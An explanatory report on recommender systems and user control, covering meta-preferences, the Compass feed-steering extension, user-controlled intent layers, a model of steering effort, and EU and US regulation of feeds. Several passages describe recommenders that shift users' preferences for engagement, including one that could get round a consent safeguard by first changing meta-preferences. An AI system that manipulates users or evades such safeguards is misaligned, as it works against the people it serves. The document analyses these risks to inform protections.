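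They also show that the same mathematical case can seem sinister or benign depending on the story attached to it. A formula based only on the click rates in the example can't be used to classify opera as benign and poker as sinister, so making that distinction requires other information.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that judging whether a recommender should change a user's preferences requires knowing the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on so many dishes. A recipe app that helped would be changing that person's tastes in a way they welcomed. But if someone enjoys poker streams and wishes they didn't, an app that strengthened the taste would be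 working against them.

On this view, the random-feed baseline fails because it penalises both changes alike. Ashton and Franklin object that two other technical proposals also fail to account for whether the person wanted to change. One serves people according to the preferences they would have had if they had never used the system, and the other stops the system from changing preferences as a means to more engagement.

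People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to start liking opera by learning about it, but object if an app had played it every evening until they liked it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would affect someone's preferences and ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

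This requires accurate predictions of how real people will change, which researchers have so far managed only for simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could get round the safeguard by changing the meta-preferences first. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences but don't know how easily a system could shift them. A platform could reduce the risk by asking people when they join what they would like to become interested in, and checking later changes against those answers. That would help new users much more than people who have used the same feed for ten years, whose answers may already reflect what it has shown them.

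## Would control over the profile protect users?

Asking new users what they would like to become interested in would give them some say over how a recommender changes them. A more ambitious proposal is to give people control of the whole profile, so they can read it, correct it, take it to another service or switch it off. The owner of the automated pantry could then read the note about Doritos, let the pantry use it to keep the bags small, and forbid the pantry's manufacturer from sharing it with a company that sells snacks.

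Giving users control over the profile would keep the benefits of a detailed profile and remove much of the danger, if people use the controls and the controls change what the system does. At present, people make little use of the controls that platforms offer, and those controls have little effect on what the system does.

### Buttons that few people press

Most large platforms let people mark a post "not interested", ask for more or less of something, hide an advertisement and delete their history. In December 2025 Instagram began showing people an editable list of the topics it has inferred they like in Reels. Bluesky lets users build whole feeds from their own rules.

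Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, review research on why so few people use such controls. Many never find the settings pages, and those who do tend to forget about them. Buttons in the feed are easier to find, but users can't see what pressing one does, so they have to guess how often to press it. Some rewatch videos instead, hoping this will change what the system recommends. Earlier research suggests that negative feedback on YouTube has little effect.

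Even a profile that people fill in themselves may have little effect on what a system recommends. Automated investment services ask clients about their goals and attitude to risk, then choose a portfolio. According to Gamba and colleagues, audits from around 2018 to 2020 found that some of the questions had no observable effect on the client's risk category. Services that put a client in the same category could also choose substantially different portfolios. A platform could likewise show someone an accurate list of their interests but rank their feed mostly by something else.

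### Prompting people while they scroll

Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. While people are watching, it prompts them to say what they want, then changes the feed to match.

1. The user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". For example, someone might ask for more scientific fun facts and fewer gaming clips. A language model turns each request into a short list of the kinds of video it covers, which the user can edit.
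2. YouTube loads videos before the user reaches them, which gives Compass time to check them. A language model describes each one from its title, other details and three still images, and Compass measures how similar the description is to each preference.
3. Compass removes videos that clearly match an "Avoid" preference. When it is unsure about a match, it asks the user and revises the preference to fit the answer.
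4. It also suggests new preferences. Someone who watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one may get a suggestion to avoid gaming. Regular summaries show people what they have been watching.
5. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, Compass finds suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube will recommend more. If YouTube is slow to respond, Compass puts matching videos straight into the feed.

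Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, who each used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. People with the simpler version had to open a separate page to change a preference or start another round of background viewing.

| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
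| Rounds of background viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Share of the feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The seven people with the simpler version made one change in total, and one of them forgot it was there. Compass users made 73 of their 92 changes without leaving the feed. This suggests that people neglect controls partly because of where platforms put them, not only because they are happy with what they see. Compass users also felt more in control, and the two groups found their versions about equally easy to use.

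The results are less informative about whether people were better off. Compass users gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference could be due to chance in such a small group. Both versions hid videos that matched "Avoid" preferences, and no group used the ordinary feed, so the study can't show how well Compass protects people from videos they find hard to resist. People's requests were mostly for subjects, such as the history of the Beatles, and rarely concerned compulsive use. The feed followed what they wrote, which may not be what they would want after more thought.

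Compass also doesn't shrink YouTube's own profile of the user. YouTube still records what the person watches and learns more about what they want from the background viewing. The preferences also pass through OpenAI's language models, and the list of things to avoid partly reveals what tempts the user.

### A profile written in sentences

In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose moving control from the platform to an assistant that deals with many platforms on the user's behalf. They distinguish three kinds of record. A platform's profile consists mostly of numbers inside a model, which nobody can read. A language model can keep a profile in sentences, such as ChatGPT's memories, which people can read and correct. The third kind, a "user-controlled intent layer", holds instructions as well as facts. It could include a wish to avoid emotionally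 intense films this week, a preference for quiet hotels over photogenic ones, and limits on what the assistant may do or share.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to restrict which films it suggests. The assistant keeps the instruction as a sentence the user can change, along with a structured record of what it covers, when it expires, who may see it, and whether the user stated it or the assistant inferred it. A numerical version lets software compare the instruction quickly with thousands of films. When the user asks for something to watch, the assistant passes the restriction to a streaming service and checks the service's suggestions. The user could take the same record to a different streaming service, or withdraw it.

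Separating what users say from what the assistant infers would be an improvement. A person who spends a week shopping for a friend's baby could see that the assistant had inferred a lasting interest in prams, and delete that inference. The assistant could also reveal less than platforms now collect. For example, it could tell a hotel that a guest wants a quiet room without revealing that the guest has been sleeping badly.

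Liu and colleagues have not built or tested this system, and they pair each benefit with a risk. A readable record that covers someone's shopping, travel and health is more revealing than any one platform's profile. Users benefit from being able to move it only if they can also stop earlier recipients from using their copies. The assistant still has to decide what to do when someone asks for documentaries but watches crime shows. The platforms also keep their own profiles, so the streaming service could continue to rank by the person's past viewing.

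Letting users edit their profiles doesn't change who pays the assistant's owner. A user with sore knees might leave an accurate note about their knees in the profile because it helps the assistant choose good shoes. The owner could still use that note to sell them a $150 pair.

### How far ahead a user has to think

Without an assistant, people have to steer a feed by choosing what to watch or ignore. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In the model, a person's deliberate self decides whether to play an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm recommends whatever will keep people engaged longest.

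One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music to work to but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to this person and the singer's songs 8. The person listens to the singer for longer, and the service recommends the singer's songs first because so many other users want them.

If the person always accepts, they get 8 each time. If they refuse once, they get nothing that time, but the service learns what kind of listener they are and plays calm music from then on. Over five recommendations, both strategies give a total of 40, so refusing pays only for someone who looks further ahead than that. In general, the person has to look ahead by more than

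r_b / (r_b − r_a)

recommendations, where r_b is the value of the item they would choose on reflection and r_a is the value of the tempting one. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the threshold would be 10 recommendations, and at 9.5 it would be 20. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the two items are nearly as good as each other, though the person also loses less each time by giving in.

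A button for showing disinterest can shorten this, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose the nuisance counts as a loss of 1, and the singer's songs hold the person's attention twice as long as calm music does. The person can then press the button and still play the singer's songs about half the time without encouraging the service to recommend them. The first step is worth about 3 (half of 8, minus 1) instead of nothing, and the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to about 3.5.

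The model probably understates the effort, because it assumes that the service already knows how each type of listener behaves and can identify a listener's type from a single refusal or button press. It also assumes that the service responds as predicted, but a button doesn't help listeners if the service largely ignores it.

Software can do much of this work. Compass ran rounds of background viewing for people who would hardly ever have started them by hand, and an assistant could repeatedly press "not interested" for its user. This seems to answer the objection about effort, but only if platforms allow such software.

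### Agents that platforms exclude or own

Google owns YouTube and the Chrome browser that Compass runs in, so it could stop Compass working by changing either. Gamba and colleagues describe how a change to Chrome weakened ad blockers, which are also extensions that act for users. Blockers could once inspect and cancel any request a web page made, but under rules Google announced in 2019, they have to give Chrome a limited list of instructions in advance. Google said the change would improve security and speed, but it also sells more advertising than anyone else. The blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, so people can keep using it if they switch browsers.

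As Gamba and colleagues point out, extensions that re-sort a feed are also limited to the list the platform has already put together. They have no information about what the platform left out or what its ranking was designed to achieve. This applies to the re-ranking by personal values that researchers tested on X. Compass partly avoids the problem by searching for videos itself.

A more capable agent could also depend on companies with interests of their own. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's governing board consists of companies such as Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and groups representing users have no formal standing. Most agents run on their provider's computers, and the provider decides which services they can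 reach. A person who uses an agent to escape one company's profile might therefore give another company a fuller one.

Defenders of user control can reply that the protocol is public and that anyone can run their own agent software. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires some of the largest platforms to let other services work with theirs. Gamba and colleagues propose going further by letting outsiders inspect what agents did and giving users a legal claim against agents that breach a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers owe their clients. Their proposal addresses the conflict of interest better than letting users edit their profiles, because it restricts what the owner may do with an accurate profile.

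### Data, objective or interface

Lawmakers can regulate the data a recommender uses, the objective it ranks by, or the interface people see. The table shows what the main measures cover as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Mainly regulates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | Data | The objective of the alternative feed |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force, with major cases undecided | Interface, and possibly the objective | No fixed limits on design |
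| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Harmful techniques | Small or gradual harms |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Interface, and data for advertising | The ranking of ordinary posts |
| US suits over harm to minors | In the courts | Interface | Ranking |

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

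A reverse-chronological feed would satisfy this rule, but so would a list of the most-clicked items nationally, which is still ranked by engagement. The platform also doesn't have to make the option the default. And because the option removes the profile completely, it doesn't help someone who wants their request for fewer crime shows to be saved. Gamba and colleagues cite early audits which found that platforms had done little to implement the required choices.

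**Systemic risks.** The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that Article 34 requires the same platforms to assess the risks from their design and use. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The European Commission has used these duties against TikTok and Meta, though its findings so far are preliminary.

The first, in February 2026, concerned features such as TikTok's endless scrolling, which the Commission thinks can put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its parent company's worldwide turnover. In July the Commission made a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's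 autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, the Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

The newest finding, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (6 November 2026), concerns the ranking more directly. The Commission objects that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The harm comes from the repetition, though each video may obey TikTok's rules.

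TikTok has models that break up runs of similar videos. But Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's risk report doesn't state how much repetition these models allow. To support its rating of the remaining risk, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules, although the models deal with videos that follow the rules. It also reports how many people use its safety tools, but not whether the tools shorten these runs. A more relevant measure would be how many other sad videos TikTok shows people after they watch one, with and without its safeguards.

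If the finding stands, TikTok might have to change what its feed maximises, or only adjust the models that break up repetition. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* for binding rules on design, because quick fixes would leave the underlying problem in place.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace an EU consumer law from 2005. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, promised "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo, in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

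Article 17 would require companies to let users turn off features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and rewards for daily use. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of those who supported EU action wanted users to opt in to such features. The default could matter more than the option to change it, as it did with Meta's setting for hiding like counts.

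According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), other articles of the proposal would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. They would also ban advertisements that use profiling to target people known to be minors, or that draw on specially protected data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include it.

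That omission matters to critics of profiles because a record that someone is short of money isn't specially protected data. A bank that used such a record to advertise expensive loans might still break the proposal's general rules. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rules recognise vulnerability arising from personal circumstances. The rules also treat a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so they could apply to a feed that sells nothing. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal.

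Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

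These bans apply whatever data or objective a system uses, but they would be hard to enforce against a recommender that shows people poker streams on evenings when they are lonely. Nobody designed it to manipulate, loneliness may not count as a social situation, and a regulator would have to connect the recommendations to serious harm. The bans probably wouldn't cover a feed that wastes half an hour of millions of people's evenings.

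Australia's government proposed rules on algorithmic feeds in 2026, but press reports differ on whether the rules would let people opt out of the feeds or make a chronological feed the default. An opt-out would probably reach few people. A chronological default would change the feed's objective for everyone who left the setting alone. However, an experiment on X suggests that it might not reverse earlier changes in opinion.

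American courts have so far focused on the interface. Gamba and colleagues report that, in the consolidated lawsuits over social media's harm to minors, the court let claims about parental controls and session limits go ahead. It dismissed every claim that would have required platforms to change how they rank and display content. The families could therefore win session limits for their children while the platforms kept the same ranking formulas.
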